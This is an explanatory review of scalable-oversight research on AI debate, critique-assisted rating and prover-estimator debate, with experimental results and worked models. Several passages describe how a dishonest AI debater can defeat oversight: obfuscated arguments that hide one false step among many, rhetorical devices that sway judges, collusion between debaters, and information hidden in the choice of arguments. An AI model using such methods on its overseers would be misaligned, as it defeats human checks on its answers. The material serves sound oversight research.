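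The successful judges may also have relied on the critic more than the second condition suggests. Their scores with a critique were within three points of the critic's own score. For the larger Qwen pair, the judge's recall (roughly, the share of solutions it labelled correctly) was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong. Problems that mislead a critic are probably harder for the judge too, which would explain some of the drop. Elasky and colleagues still suspect that much of the judges' behaviour is "rubber stamping", even though the judges were told to solve the problem themselves.

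A judge that is told to check may not be able to. Elasky and colleagues found that the weaker judges made basic arithmetic mistakes when they tried. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues asked judges to write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, and accuracy stayed the same or fell. They suggested that weak judges had replaced the debaters' better reasoning with their own.

### Where human and AI judges part ways

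AI judges can be as accurate as people on average but get different claims wrong. In the COVID-19 experiment, GPT-4o was right about 69.8% of claims after a debate, and people were right about 70.1%, but GPT-4o and the human judge gave the same verdict only 67.9% of the time. Two judges with these accuracies and unrelated errors would agree on about 58% of claims. So people and GPT-4o shared some errors, but GPT-4o's errors did not reliably predict which claims a particular person would get wrong. Two people would also disagree about some claims.

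Agreement was lower still in consultancy, at 52.2%, which is no better than chance. Valentine, who worked on the 2024 experiments by Khan and colleagues, reported that in an earlier test GPT-4 also agreed with human judges much more often about the debates collected by Michael and colleagues than about the consultancies. An AI judge is therefore an especially poor substitute for a human judge who hears from only one persuasive adviser.

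Rahman and colleagues gave GPT-4o each participant's age, politics, views on COVID-19 and other characteristics to make it judge more like that person. Its agreement with participants rose to 64.7% in consultancy but stayed about the same in debates. After debates, these simulated participants were right 77% to 79% of the time, seven to eight percentage points more often than the people they imitated. An experiment that used them in place of people would have overestimated human accuracy.

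Assigning a belief to a model does not reproduce a person's belief either. Carro and colleagues instructed AI judges to adopt the same true and false general beliefs that their human judges held. Given a false belief, Claude Sonnet 4 was right 13.1% of the time before the debate and 8.1% after it, so the debate seemed to strengthen the error, while Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 3.5% to 20.2%. The judges were also told to revise their belief if the debate gave strong reasons, so the results may partly reflect how each model handled these conflicting instructions.

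Without an assigned belief, only GPT-5.2 improved significantly, from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that could be due to chance, and the small model Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues tentatively suggest that debate works best when the judge is weaker than the debaters but not too weak. People don't fit this pattern neatly, because they knew less about these subjects than the AI judges did but still gained from the debates.

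Panels of human judges gained accuracy from voting but not from discussion. Panels of Claude Sonnet 4 copies did not gain significantly from either, and their accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0% when they had to reach a consensus. In these AI panels, a judge who alone held the right answer gave it up more often than a judge who alone held the wrong one. Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in panels of seven judges drawn from several models, but those judges also had different assigned personalities, so the mix of models may not explain the gain.

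The largest gap in the evidence is whether debate helps people judge difficult reasoning. The successful debates in Elasky and colleagues' study were about code, puzzles and mathematics, and every judge was an AI model. In the closest test with people, run by OpenAI, critiques did not significantly help contractors choose between two programs.

It is also unclear whether human raters would meet the second condition. The developers who started from a GPT-4 code review kept most of its comments, and the freelancers whom Recchia and colleagues studied became more confident in wrong answers even after checking them.

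Elasky and colleagues recommend auditing both conditions before using a critic to assign rewards. For human raters, a developer could plant flaws in a set of outputs and compare how many the critic catches with how many unaided raters catch. The developer could also record whether raters open the page or run the test that a critique cites, to see whether they check its claims.

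## Does the help survive when the answering model is more persuasive?

A critic can find a real flaw and still fail to convince the rater. In the bridge example, the critic might point to page 19 in one clumsy sentence, and the model that wrote the summary might reply with three genuine quotations and a confident story about the bridge opening in stages. The rater could then accept the wrong date.

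As models become more persuasive, both sides of an argument may improve together, or, as Irving and colleagues feared, the side with the false answer may gain an advantage. In experiments with AI judges, the judges became more accurate when both debaters improved, but a weak debater defending the truth usually lost to a much stronger opponent. The evidence from human judges is more limited.

### A simple model of persuasion

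An invented model makes the difference easier to see. Suppose the log-odds that a judge picks the true answer are

ln(p / (1 − p)) = evidence + honest skill − dishonest skill,

where p is the probability that she picks the truth. "Evidence" is how strongly the facts alone pull her towards the truth, and each debater's skill pulls her towards that debater's answer.

Suppose the evidence gives the honest debater an advantage of 1 point, on the same scale as skill. If the debaters are equally skilled, the judge is right 73% of the time, whether both are beginners or both are experts. If the dishonest debater is more skilled by 1 point, the judge is right half the time. If the gap is 2 points, she is right only 27% of the time and would do better to pick the answer she finds less convincing.

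In consultancy, the adviser's skill adds to the evidence if the adviser is honest and works against it if not. The table assumes that half the advisers are honest.

| Skill of every adviser | Judge is right with an honest consultant | Judge is right with a dishonest consultant | Consultancy average | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| 1 | 88% | 50% | 69% | 73% |
| 2 | 95% | 27% | 61% | 73% |
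| 3 | 98% | 12% | 55% | 73% |

More skilled consultants lower judges' average accuracy even though they defend true and false answers equally well. As skill rises, honest consultants soon convince nearly every judge, so further skill mostly helps dishonest consultants, who still have many judges left to persuade.

Real debates can differ from this model. For example, a skilled debater may also find better evidence, which would increase the pull towards the truth.

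### When both sides improve

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when both sides become more persuasive. It used the same hidden-text task as Michael and colleagues, with AI models as debaters and consultants. Debates lasted three rounds. Each debater could write up to 150 words per round, and a consultant could write up to 300. As in the 2023 experiment, a program verified exact quotations.

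The researchers made the advisers more persuasive without training them. In best-of-N sampling, the adviser writes N versions of an argument. A second model, which has not seen the story, estimates how likely a judge is to side with each version, and the adviser uses the one with the highest estimate. In critique-and-refinement, a critic that can read the story suggests improvements, and the adviser revises its argument. Neither method uses an answer key. Best-of-N worked better than critique-and-refinement.

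To measure persuasiveness, Khan and colleagues had each pair of debaters argue every question twice, swapping sides, because some answers are easier to defend. They entered 20 debaters in a tournament of 40 matches, using four models with different amounts of sampling and revision. They then converted the win rates into Elo ratings, a system from chess. The expected win rate of a debater with rating R₁ against one with rating R₂ is

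1 / (1 + 10^((R₂ − R₁)/400)).

A 200-point lead corresponds to winning about 76% of the time. One unit of skill in the invented model equals about 174 points.

The researchers then had each debater argue against a copy of itself on 400 new questions. The higher the debater's rating, the more often the AI judge picked the correct answer. Debaters were more persuasive when they defended the correct answer, and this advantage grew with their rating. The pattern held for three AI judges.

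Among consultants, the effect was the opposite. The more often a consultant convinced the AI judge, the less accurate the judge became. The invented model predicts this, but Khan and colleagues suggest a further reason. They suggest that RLHF had already made the models good at defending correct answers and poor at defending wrong ones, so selecting the most convincing version improved the dishonest arguments more.

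The invented model predicts that accuracy in debate stays the same when both sides improve equally. Accuracy rose, so better debaters must also have made the evidence count for more, probably because they used more and longer verified quotations. The researchers found that the honest debater had chosen poor quotations in 67% of the debates that human judges got wrong, a mistake that a better debater can avoid. In 74% of the consultancies that human judges got wrong, the judge had failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant, and a better consultant makes that evidence harder to get.

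Another test supports this explanation. An AI judge was most accurate when the debaters could only quote the story, less accurate when they could both quote and argue, and least accurate when they could only argue. The human judges in the 2022 experiments by Parrish and colleagues also gained from quotations but not from arguments. Khan and colleagues warn that without verified quotations, a dishonest debater could invent a version of the story.

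### Did stronger debaters help people too?

In the main test with people, 21 judges gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions. The debaters and consultants were copies of GPT-4-Turbo that chose the best of 16 arguments.

| Accuracy | No adviser | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI judges | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Human judges | 60% | 78% | 88% |

The figure for people with no adviser comes from a separate set of questions. Human judges were equally accurate whether or not they could question the debaters, which weakens the informal evidence from the 2023 pilot that questioning them helps. In debates where judges could not question the debaters, keeping only verdicts given with at least 75% confidence left 65% of the questions and raised accuracy to 94%.

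These results show that debate can help people when both debaters are persuasive. To test whether accuracy also rises as the debaters improve, Khan and colleagues collected 519 more verdicts on advisers with lower ratings, one based on Claude 2.1 and one on GPT-3.5. Human judges were less accurate in these advisers' debates than in any of the experiments with GPT-4 debaters, where accuracy ranged from 86% to 92%.

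But the weaker debaters were different models, and the judges saw different questions. The weaker models may have understood the stories less well, so persuasiveness may not explain the drop. The most heavily optimised GPT-4 debater produced 88% accuracy, which was not the highest in the range.

The two weaker debaters also led to very similar results with people, although AI judges had rated them 139 points apart. So AI judges' ratings are only a rough guide to what persuades people.

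Two features of the experiment favoured debate. First, models defending a wrong answer sometimes conceded, which made the judge's task trivial, though the researchers rewrote the models' instructions to make this rarer. Second, the judges' only disadvantage was missing information. When Claude 2 judged debates between GPT-4 models on exam questions with no hidden information, it did no better than when it answered alone.

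### When the false side is ahead

The tournament paired unequal debaters, so it can show what happens when the dishonest side is stronger, which a debate between two copies of a model cannot. Khan and colleagues published only each debater's average win rate across both sides of the questions, but that average limits how often the weaker debater could have won when arguing for the truth.

If a debater wins 18% of its debates and defends the true answer in half of them, it wins at most 36% of the debates in which it defends the true answer. It reaches 36% only if it never wins with a false answer. The table applies this reasoning to three of the most unequal matches, all judged by GPT-4-Turbo.

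| Weaker debater | Stronger debater | Weaker debater's win rate | Highest possible win rate when it defended the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, one draft | GPT-3.5, best of 16 drafts | 22.6% | 45% |
| GPT-3.5, best of 8 | GPT-4-Turbo, best of 32 | 18.1% | 36% |
| GPT-3.5, one draft | Claude 2.1, revised using the best of 16 critiques | 13.5% | 27% |

In all three matches, the stronger debater won most of the debates in which it defended the false answer. In the first row, both sides used the same model, except that one could choose among 16 drafts. The true figures are probably below these limits. If the evidence is worth 1, as in the invented model, GPT-4-Turbo has a lead of about 1.8 over GPT-3.5, and the honest GPT-3.5 debater would win 31% of the time.

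Part of GPT-4-Turbo's lead over GPT-3.5 came from using fewer fake quotations from the source text, since the judge was instructed to distrust any quotation that the program had not verified. A debater that uses fake quotations might lose for different reasons than one that quotes accurately but argues badly. The models are old, and the researchers did not run such unequal matches with human judges.

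The opponent should be about as capable as the model under review. The simplest choice is a copy of the same model, but both copies need the same number of attempts. A developer who wants to use a different model as the critic can compare the two by having them debate many questions, with each model arguing both sides. This test needs no answer key because the win rate depends only on the judge's choices.

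### When the judge is the weaker party

The judge may also be weaker than both debaters. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) studied this gap using games between an overseer and a model that tries to defeat oversight, with AI models in every role. In the debate game, the judge was the overseer and the debaters were on the other side, so the rating gaps compare the judge with the debaters, not an honest debater with a dishonest one.

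On three of the four question sets, the judge's rating in the debate game rose with its general ability, while the debaters' ratings stayed roughly constant as their general ability increased. On the fourth set, neither the judge's nor the debaters' ratings changed much. Engels and colleagues expected the debaters' ratings to stay roughly constant because the debaters work against each other. Equal gains in skill also cancel out in the invented model.

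The researchers then used the fitted ratings to estimate how well oversight would work in a chain, where a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees a still stronger one. Every step has to succeed, so three steps that each succeed 80% of the time, for example, give the whole chain a 51% chance of success.

With a 400-point gap in general ability between the first overseer and the final model, the estimated chance of success was 51.7% for debate and between 9.4% and 13.5% for the three other games, which included finding backdoors hidden in code. These estimates, which are lower for larger gaps, are projections from a fitted model, since nobody ran the full chain.

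Engels and colleagues also assumed that the debaters would really oppose each other. They note that advanced debaters might cooperate to deceive the judge, and that some positions may be easier to argue for whether or not they are true.

### What rhetoric alone can add

One side can also gain a lead through style. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested this with human judges in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*. They had AI models debate four detective stories. One side accused the real culprit, and the other accused the innocent suspect readers had most often thought guilty. Each of the 369 participants read one six-turn debate without seeing the story, then chose a side.

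In most debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's arguments using one of four devices:

- **Anchoring:** the debater keeps returning to the facts in its opening statement.
- **Verbosity:** the debater uses more words and adds a further supporting reason.
- **Jargon:** the debater uses technical or legal-sounding terms.
- **Fallacy:** the debater relies on a flawed form of reasoning, such as a false choice between two options.

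They applied the devices equally often to the side that was right and the side that was wrong. On average, verdicts moved 8.6 percentage points towards the altered side (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for individual devices ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant.

The average effect of such a rhetorical device was 0.37 on the log-odds scale. If the evidence favors the truth by 1 on that scale and only the dishonest side uses the device, the judge's chance of picking the truth falls from 73% to 65%. Rhetoric of this kind would change some close verdicts, but it has far less effect than the gaps between models in the 2024 tournament.

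The raw results are less regular than the average suggests.

| Debate | Human judges | Chose the side that spoke first |
|---|---|---|
| Neither side altered | 72 | 70.8% |
| First speaker altered | 148 | 66.9% |
| Second speaker altered | 149 | 49.7% |

The 8.6 points are half the difference between the last two rows. The devices seem to have helped only the second speaker when compared with the unaltered debates. There are few unaltered debates, so this may be chance, but it leaves some doubt about whether the devices help both speakers equally.

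The way Liu and colleagues selected the altered debates may have made the effect larger. Before the experiment, they showed each altered debate to six AI judges and kept it only if at least one judge moved towards the altered side and none moved away. Otherwise, they generated a new version. The result therefore applies to rhetoric chosen because it worked on AI judges, and ordinary jargon or wordiness may have less effect.

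The opponent also couldn't respond to the rewritten arguments, because the researchers changed one side's turns and left the other side's as they were. A live opponent could have pointed out the fallacy or put the jargon into plain words. The experiment shows that people respond to these devices when nobody exposes them, but not how much a good opponent would reduce the effect.

The published figures imply that even in debates without the devices, judges were right about 51% of the time, which is no better than guessing. In the invented model, this means the evidence had almost no weight. Rhetoric can change verdicts most when the evidence is this weak, so the shift might be smaller in debates with clear evidence.

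Liu and colleagues also report that judges were right 63% of the time when the honest side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second, which they attribute to speaking order. The difference may instead come from the stories themselves, because the honest side spoke first in two stories and second in the other two, and the researchers never swapped the order within a story. Among judges who explained their verdicts, accuracy ranged from 29% on one story to 72% on another.

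It is unclear whether raters could protect themselves by watching for rhetoric. The 88 judges who correctly identified the altered side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the other judges. However, they identified it after giving their verdict, and people may call an argument biased because they have already rejected it. Experience with debates did not make judges more accurate. Confidence was not a sign of accuracy either, since judges who rated their confidence at 6 or 7 out of 7 were right less than half the time.

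### How persuasive current models are

Michael and colleagues (2023) used trained human debaters to stand in for future AI. Current models are already more persuasive than such debaters in written conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with several groups of human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after discussing it by text with a person or an AI model.

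The strongest human group was 56 elite debaters, each a semifinalist or better at a leading international tournament. They chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and could win cash prizes. They moved participants' agreement by 8.3 points compared with a neutral chat, and AI moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In a separate experiment, AI raised more than three times as much money for charity as professional fundraisers did.

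Much of this advantage came from the amount of text. The debaters wrote 54 words per reply and took about 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words almost immediately. Hackenburg and colleagues then invited 43 of the debaters back and coached them for about eight hours, letting them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. The AI still led by 4.1 points. The lead disappeared when the AI had to roughly match the length and speed of the debaters' earlier replies.

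The participants gave opinions on policy, so their answers were not right or wrong. Each heard from only one persuader, which is closer to consultancy than to debate. The results therefore don't show how often a persuasive AI would lead a rater to accept a false answer, or how well an opponent could prevent it.

They do suggest that a human expert would often be too weak an opponent for a current model in written debate, at least without limits on length. An AI opponent could match the model's speed and volume. Word limits may also help, and Khan and colleagues had already introduced them because AI judges favoured longer arguments. But limiting the debate does not shorten the answer under review, which may still be long and detailed, and the amount of information in it can itself persuade a rater.

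### Whether critics keep pace

Critique-assisted rating has a similar problem, because the critic will find fewer of the remaining flaws if answers improve faster than critiques. Saunders and colleagues measured the quality of both answers and critiques in 2022, separately from their experiment on helping raters list flaws. They trained models of five capability levels to write summaries and critique them, then asked people whether the critiques were valid and helpful.

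More capable models wrote summaries that were harder to fault. The share of summaries in which people found no flaw rose from under 15% for the weakest models to over 30% for the best. Even when people had found a flaw, critics were less likely to write a helpful critique of a summary from a more capable model. Yet more capable models were better at critiquing their own summaries, because their ability to find flaws had improved faster than their ability to write summaries without obvious ones.

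As in debate, a critic can keep up with the model that writes the answers only if it improves along with that model. The evidence is limited because the people who judged the critiques could have missed flaws themselves. The trend was also less clear on simpler tasks with an answer key, such as addition and alphabetizing words.

Saunders and colleagues saw no strong reason to think critics would always keep pace. They trained their models only to imitate human examples, so they did not know whether the trend would hold if reinforcement learning rewarded one model for convincing answers and another for good critiques.

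### Flaws that a model detects but does not explain

To keep pace with a more persuasive answering model, a critic must also put the flaws it detects into words. Suppose a critic compares two summaries about a bridge, one that gives the year 1887 and one that says "the late 1870s". It may rate the first as more likely to contain a flaw but criticise it only for leaving out the architect, without mentioning the date.

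To measure how often this happens, Saunders and colleagues compared three abilities on the same scale:

1. **Generation:** the average quality of a single answer from the model.
2. **Discrimination:** the quality of the better of two answers, as chosen by the model's own estimate of whether each contains a flaw.
3. **Critique:** the quality of the better of two answers, as chosen by the critiques. The model critiques both, a person judges how serious each valid criticism is, and the answer with the less serious flaw wins.

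If discrimination produces better answers than critique, the model has useful information that its critiques leave out. One way to measure answer quality is the share of comparisons in which the chosen answer beats a random answer from the same model. A single answer scores 50% by definition, and perfect selection from two answers scores 75%, so the differences between the three abilities all fall within 25 points.

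On summaries, models were better at detecting flaws (discrimination) than at pointing them out (critique), and the gap stayed about the same from the weakest model to the strongest. More capable models wrote better critiques, but they also detected more flaws, so their critiques still omitted some of the flaws they detected. Among tasks with an answer key, models were also better at discrimination on logic puzzles, but they were better at critique on addition and reading comprehension.

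Critique can outperform discrimination because a person checks each criticism, while nobody checks the model's discrimination judgments. The model can suggest a flaw it is unsure about, and the person will dismiss the suggestion if it is wrong.

The gap on summaries may overstate how many specific flaws the models had detected. Saunders and colleagues point out that a model might recognise the writing style of a person whose summaries often contain errors, and so correctly predict that a summary is flawed without identifying the flaw. In that case, better training in writing critiques would not close the gap, because the model has no specific flaw to describe.

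A developer could still use this information by showing raters the model's estimate of how likely an answer is to contain a flaw, even when the model's critique includes nothing serious. In the bridge example, a high estimate would give the rater a reason to keep reading after she had dismissed the complaint about the architect. But she would have to take the estimate on trust and find page 19 herself.

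## Can a false answer be built so that no critic can expose it?

In the bridge example, anyone can settle the question by quoting page 19. Other false arguments can't be refuted by quoting a single passage. The error is in one of many steps, and a critic who is sure the conclusion is wrong may not know which one. Researchers call these obfuscated arguments.

In debates about physics, people have built arguments for false answers that critics couldn't expose, and nobody has found a general way to do so. Newer debate rules let a critic win without finding the error, but some true answers also lose under those rules.

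### How dishonest debaters won at physics

The problem came up in experiments at OpenAI in 2020. *Debate update*, by Barnes and Christiano, describes how people debated physics questions, including one about an iceberg and one about a ball on a string, before human judges. One debater defended the right answer and the other a wrong one. Judges had to pass a reasoning test but get at least one easy physics question wrong, so that they could follow an argument but not solve the problem themselves.

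The dishonest debaters had several ways of confusing the judge, and the researchers changed the rules to stop each one.

| What the dishonest debater did | New rule |
|---|---|
| Avoided precise answers and steered away from weak points | Both sides list specific claims and objections, and the next round covers only one of them |
| Made true claims that together gave a false impression | The opponent can make the next round about whether the claims support the answer |
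| Used a vague phrase and decided later what it meant | The opponent can question a copy of the debater that hasn't seen the later rounds |
| Kept returning to the same question | Choosing the topic of the next round costs points |
| Claimed to be 99.99% sure when 98% was right | Debaters score points for accurate probabilities, not for wins |

The last rule is needed because a debater who exaggerates a claim with a 98% chance of being true looks slightly better the 98% of the time it turns out to be true. The researchers could not copy a human debater, so one option was to have a teammate answer the questions after reading only the earlier part of the debate.

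Even with these rules, a dishonest debater could win with an obfuscated argument. To build one, she picks a subclaim that would support her answer and that has about a 50% chance of being true if her answer is wrong. She then argues that the subclaim is true and that it implies her answer. If the answer is wrong, at least one of these two claims is false, but neither debater knows which. She defends each claim in the same way, splitting it into two more claims, and repeats the process with those.

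Barnes and Christiano use formal logic to show how a debater can hide the error in a false answer among many claims. Let F be the false answer and A a statement that is as likely to be true as false. The debater claims "A" and "A implies F". An implication is false only if its first part is true and its second part is false, so if A is true, the second claim is false, and if A is false, the first is. To defend any claim X, she then picks another uncertain statement B and claims "B implies X" and "(B implies X) implies X". If X is true, both are true. If X is false, exactly one is false, and which one depends on B. Each round replaces every claim with two, so after seven rounds there are 128 claims, only one of which is false.

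The experiments are stronger evidence that people can build such arguments than that the arguments often work. Barnes and Christiano published examples but no count of how often judges were fooled, and they did not systematically test whether other experts could find the errors. It was less clear that obfuscation helped in free-form debates, because dishonest debaters had many other tricks. Michael and colleagues describe the experiments as small.

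### One false step in a hundred

Suppose a model outputs the claim that an old bridge can carry a 40-tonne lorry, supported by a 100-step calculation with one wrong step. The critic has learned from thousands of similar bridges that this one would fail, but it cannot find the wrong step. The judge has time to check one step.

If she picks a step at random, she finds the error 1 time in 100. The other 99 times she sees a correct step, just as she would if the whole calculation were right. If she initially gave the calculation a 50% chance of being correct, seeing one correct step raises that to only 50.3%. To have a 90% chance of finding the error, she would have to check 90 of the steps, which is nearly all of the argument.

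The judge can't reject the calculation just because the critic insists it contains an error, since a dishonest critic could say the same about any long, correct argument. Honest arguments in the physics debates were also long. Barnes and Christiano give two examples that had more than 20 claims even with much of the argument missing. To side with the honest debater, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a single claim, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to ask.

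The critic can detect that something is wrong but cannot explain what, much like the critics that Saunders and colleagues studied. It relies on a pattern learned from many bridges, which a layperson cannot check step by step. Barnes and Christiano think debate is poorly suited to this kind of knowledge. A second debate about whether the argument looks suspicious may not help, for the same reason.

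### What the theory guarantees

In theory, debate can find one error among far more than 100 steps. Suppose a calculation has about a million steps. The first debater states the calculation's result at the halfway point, and the second says which half contains the error. They keep splitting the chosen half in the same way, and after 20 rounds the judge has only one step to check.

Irving and colleagues proved in 2018 that if both debaters play perfectly, a judge who can only do quick checks can settle any problem in the class PSPACE. This class contains the problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if solving them would take an astronomically long time. Barnes and Christiano report that questioning copies of a debater extends the result to a larger class.

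Both results assume debaters with unlimited computing power, who can always identify which half contains the error. A critic that can't do this has to guess at every split. An argument with 128 steps requires seven splits, so the chance of guessing right every time is again 1 in 128. Barnes and Christiano concluded that if the honest debater has limited computing power, judges can essentially trust only arguments short enough for the debaters to write out and check in full.

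A later method, doubly-efficient debate, works with debaters of limited computing power. One debater writes out every step of the argument. If a step depends on human judgment, the debater estimates how likely people are to answer yes. The opponent can stop the debate at any step it disputes, and the judge then checks only that step. Because every step is written out, an honest opponent with similar computing power can find an error.

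The price is that someone has to write the complete argument. For a large piece of software, this would mean explaining how and why every part of the code works. The guarantee also requires a huge number of human judgments. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, give the number needed to settle one disputed step as

192 × d² × log 100, where d is 150 × K, rounded up.

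K measures how much small errors in individual steps can affect the final result. With K = 1, the formula gives more than eight million judgments. No developer could ask people the same question millions of times, although the number does not grow with the length of the argument, and proofs like this often use larger constants than necessary.

### Winning without finding the error

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) propose a different kind of debate, in which the critic, called the estimator, only has to say how likely each part of an argument is to be true. The other debater, the prover, has to show that these probabilities are wrong.

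1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives the probability that the correct answer is yes.
2. The prover breaks its answer into subclaims.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another.
4. The prover picks a subclaim and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low.
5. The prover breaks this subclaim into smaller ones, and the estimator gives new probabilities. The prover gains points if these are inconsistent with the earlier probability in the direction it predicted, and loses points if they are inconsistent in the other direction.
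6. After several rounds, the subclaims are simple enough for a person to judge, and the human verdict replaces the estimator's probabilities.

When the prover says a probability p is too low, it gains 1 − p if the claim is true and loses p if the claim is false. When it says p is too high, it loses 1 − p if the claim is true and gains p if the claim is false.

In the lorry example, the estimator can reply that exactly one of the 100 steps is wrong and that each is equally likely to be the wrong one. Each step then has a 99% chance of being right, while the conclusion has no chance at all. If the prover does not know where the error is either, it can only pick a step at random. Suppose it says that 99% is too low. In 99 cases out of 100 it gains 0.01, and in the remaining case it loses 0.99:

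0.99 × 0.01 − 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.

On average the prover gains nothing, so the estimator can reject the conclusion without finding the error.

But a dishonest estimator can give the same reply when all 100 steps are correct. The prover again says that 99% is too low, and is now right whichever step it picks. It gains only 0.01, however, so the estimator can reject a true conclusion with almost no penalty.

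Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require the prover's breakdown to be stable. Suppose each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being judged wrongly. The breakdown is ρ-stable if the conclusion then has at most a probability ρ × ε of being wrong. In the lorry example, a 1% chance of error in each step can make the conclusion certain to be wrong, so ρ is 100.

They contrast this with a claim that most studies find a drug effective. Suppose 60 out of 90 studies do. The claim stays true unless at least 15 of those 60, a quarter of them, are flawed. For the claim to be certainly wrong, the 60 studies must have an average chance of at least 25% of being flawed, so ρ is only 4. To deny the claim, the estimator has to be far off about many individual studies, and the prover can gain points by picking one of them.

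An argument fails the condition when its conclusion depends on every one of many steps, as in a long mathematical proof. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could prove mathematical subclaims in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step, and use prover-estimator debate for the rest. A prover needs only one stable argument, so in the lorry example it could cite several independent load tests instead of the long calculation. One faulty test would then not change the conclusion.

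If the prover knows only unstable arguments for a true answer, the answer loses. The protection against false answers does not depend on stability, so the method leans towards rejecting true answers rather than accepting false ones. This is a sensible default for training a model, but it could teach the model to avoid true answers that are hard to support with independent evidence.

The guarantee also has other limits:

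- The honest prover must know the correct answer to every subclaim it raises.
- The rules reward correct answers on average, so individual verdicts can still be wrong.
- The estimator may need much more computing power than the prover if there are many subclaims per round. The bound on the extra work contains a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims. That is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten, so the debaters would have to split the 100 steps over several rounds.
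- The proof shows that a good estimator exists, but it constructs that estimator using the correct answers, which nobody has in practice. Developers would have to hope that training finds one.

The team fixed an error in an early version of the proof by changing the definition of stability. They leave experiments with language models to future work.

### When the judge makes mistakes too

In these results, human judgments are correct by definition. Zhang and colleagues drop this assumption in a simpler setting, where one AI model defends a claim and a person questions it. The person accepts the claim after enough successful checks and rejects it as soon as a check fails or the rounds run out.

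Two error rates matter in their model. A check can miss an error even when the person carries it out correctly, because it looks at only part of the claim. The person can also carry out the check wrongly. Suppose a conference organiser checks a schedule against one of its 20 requirements, chosen at random. If the schedule breaks only one requirement, the check misses the problem 95% of the time, even if the organiser makes no mistakes.

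Zhang and colleagues show how to keep the risk of ever accepting a false claim below a chosen limit, whatever the model outputs. For a true claim, the chance of acceptance is at least the product, over all rounds, of the chance that the model answers adequately and the chance that the person checks correctly. More checks therefore catch more false claims but also give a true claim more chances to fail.

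Suppose the person makes a mistake in 2% of checks, and a model defending a true claim answers adequately 99% of the time. A true claim then has a chance of at least 0.99 × 0.98, or about 97%, of passing each round. A false claim passes a round only if the check misses the error or the person makes a mistake, so its chance of passing is at most the sum of those two probabilities. The table shows how many checks keep the risk of accepting a false claim below 5%.

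| Chance that a correct check misses the error | Checks needed | Guaranteed acceptance of a true claim |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 86% |
| 80% | 16 | 62% |
| 95% | 99 | 5% |
| 99% | No number is enough | – |

The first row could describe a good randomised test of a calculation. The third row is the conference schedule, where weak but easy checks cause almost every correct schedule to be rejected in the worst case. The last row is the 100-step argument with one false step. Its two error rates add up to 101%, so the bound gives no protection. In the worst case, the person makes her mistake exactly at the false step, and more checks do not help.

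A developer therefore needs checks that people can carry out reliably and that are likely to reveal an error wherever it is. Smaller checks are usually easier. In an example by Zhang and colleagues about multiplying tables of numbers, five small randomised checks meet the targets for both kinds of error, but redoing the whole multiplication with the same effort does not. However, they assumed, rather than measured, how hard each task would be for a person. Their simulations used AI models in both roles, and answers that the AI checker accepted at once were more accurate than the rest for only some pairs of models.

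Evidence from human judges is less encouraging. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment by Saunders and others in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges could identify some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on individual steps varied widely, and combining those verdicts did not give a reliable result.

### Mistakes that a jury cannot correct

A majority vote on each step helps if most judges are right and they make different mistakes, as with the panels in Carro and colleagues' experiments.

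A larger jury is more likely to be wrong when most people share the same misconception. Suppose judges decide independently, and each is right 80% of the time on ordinary questions but only 20% of the time on misleading ones, which make up a tenth of all questions.

| Human judges per question | Accuracy on ordinary questions | Accuracy on misleading questions | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
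| 1 | 80% | 20% | 74% |
| 3 | 90% | 10% | 82% |
| 11 | 99% | 1% | 89% |

Overall accuracy rises with jury size but cannot exceed 90%. Debate can make this worse, because a dishonest debater who knows about the misconception can steer the debate towards a misleading question, on which a jury of eleven is almost always wrong and nearly unanimous. Expertise may not prevent this. Liu and colleagues, who tested how rhetoric sways judges, cite evidence that even trained judges rely too much on the first number they hear and make errors in statistical reasoning.

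*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), which Irving co-wrote, draws the same distinction. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. The sketch assumes that random human errors will cancel out during training, so developers need to worry only about systematic ones. They would have to show that these errors stay below some limit, but nobody yet knows what limit is low enough. The sketch describes getting good human judgments as one of the hardest parts of the case.

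Even a judge who always reaches the right verdict may be open to influence. Holland and colleagues point out that a debater can often choose among many honest arguments that would win, and can use that choice to convey information unrelated to the question. In their model, the amount of this information can grow in proportion to the number of rounds, even though every claim is accurate enough to pass the judge's checks.

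### Can developers meet the conditions?

A developer can't tell from these results whether a particular question has a stable argument, or how often raters share a misconception about it. In an online comment, Irving says that scalable oversight experiments since the physics debates have been too weak in various ways to detect obfuscated arguments. The gains in those experiments are therefore little evidence that the problem has gone away. He hopes for more debates with human participants and sets of questions designed to bring out obfuscation.

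In August 2026, Irving discussed scalable oversight with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long been pessimistic about controlling advanced AI. According to *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026), Yudkowsky expects superalignment, the task of making AI safe when it is far more capable than people, to be "beyond the reach of current human institutions". Irving signalled strong disagreement.

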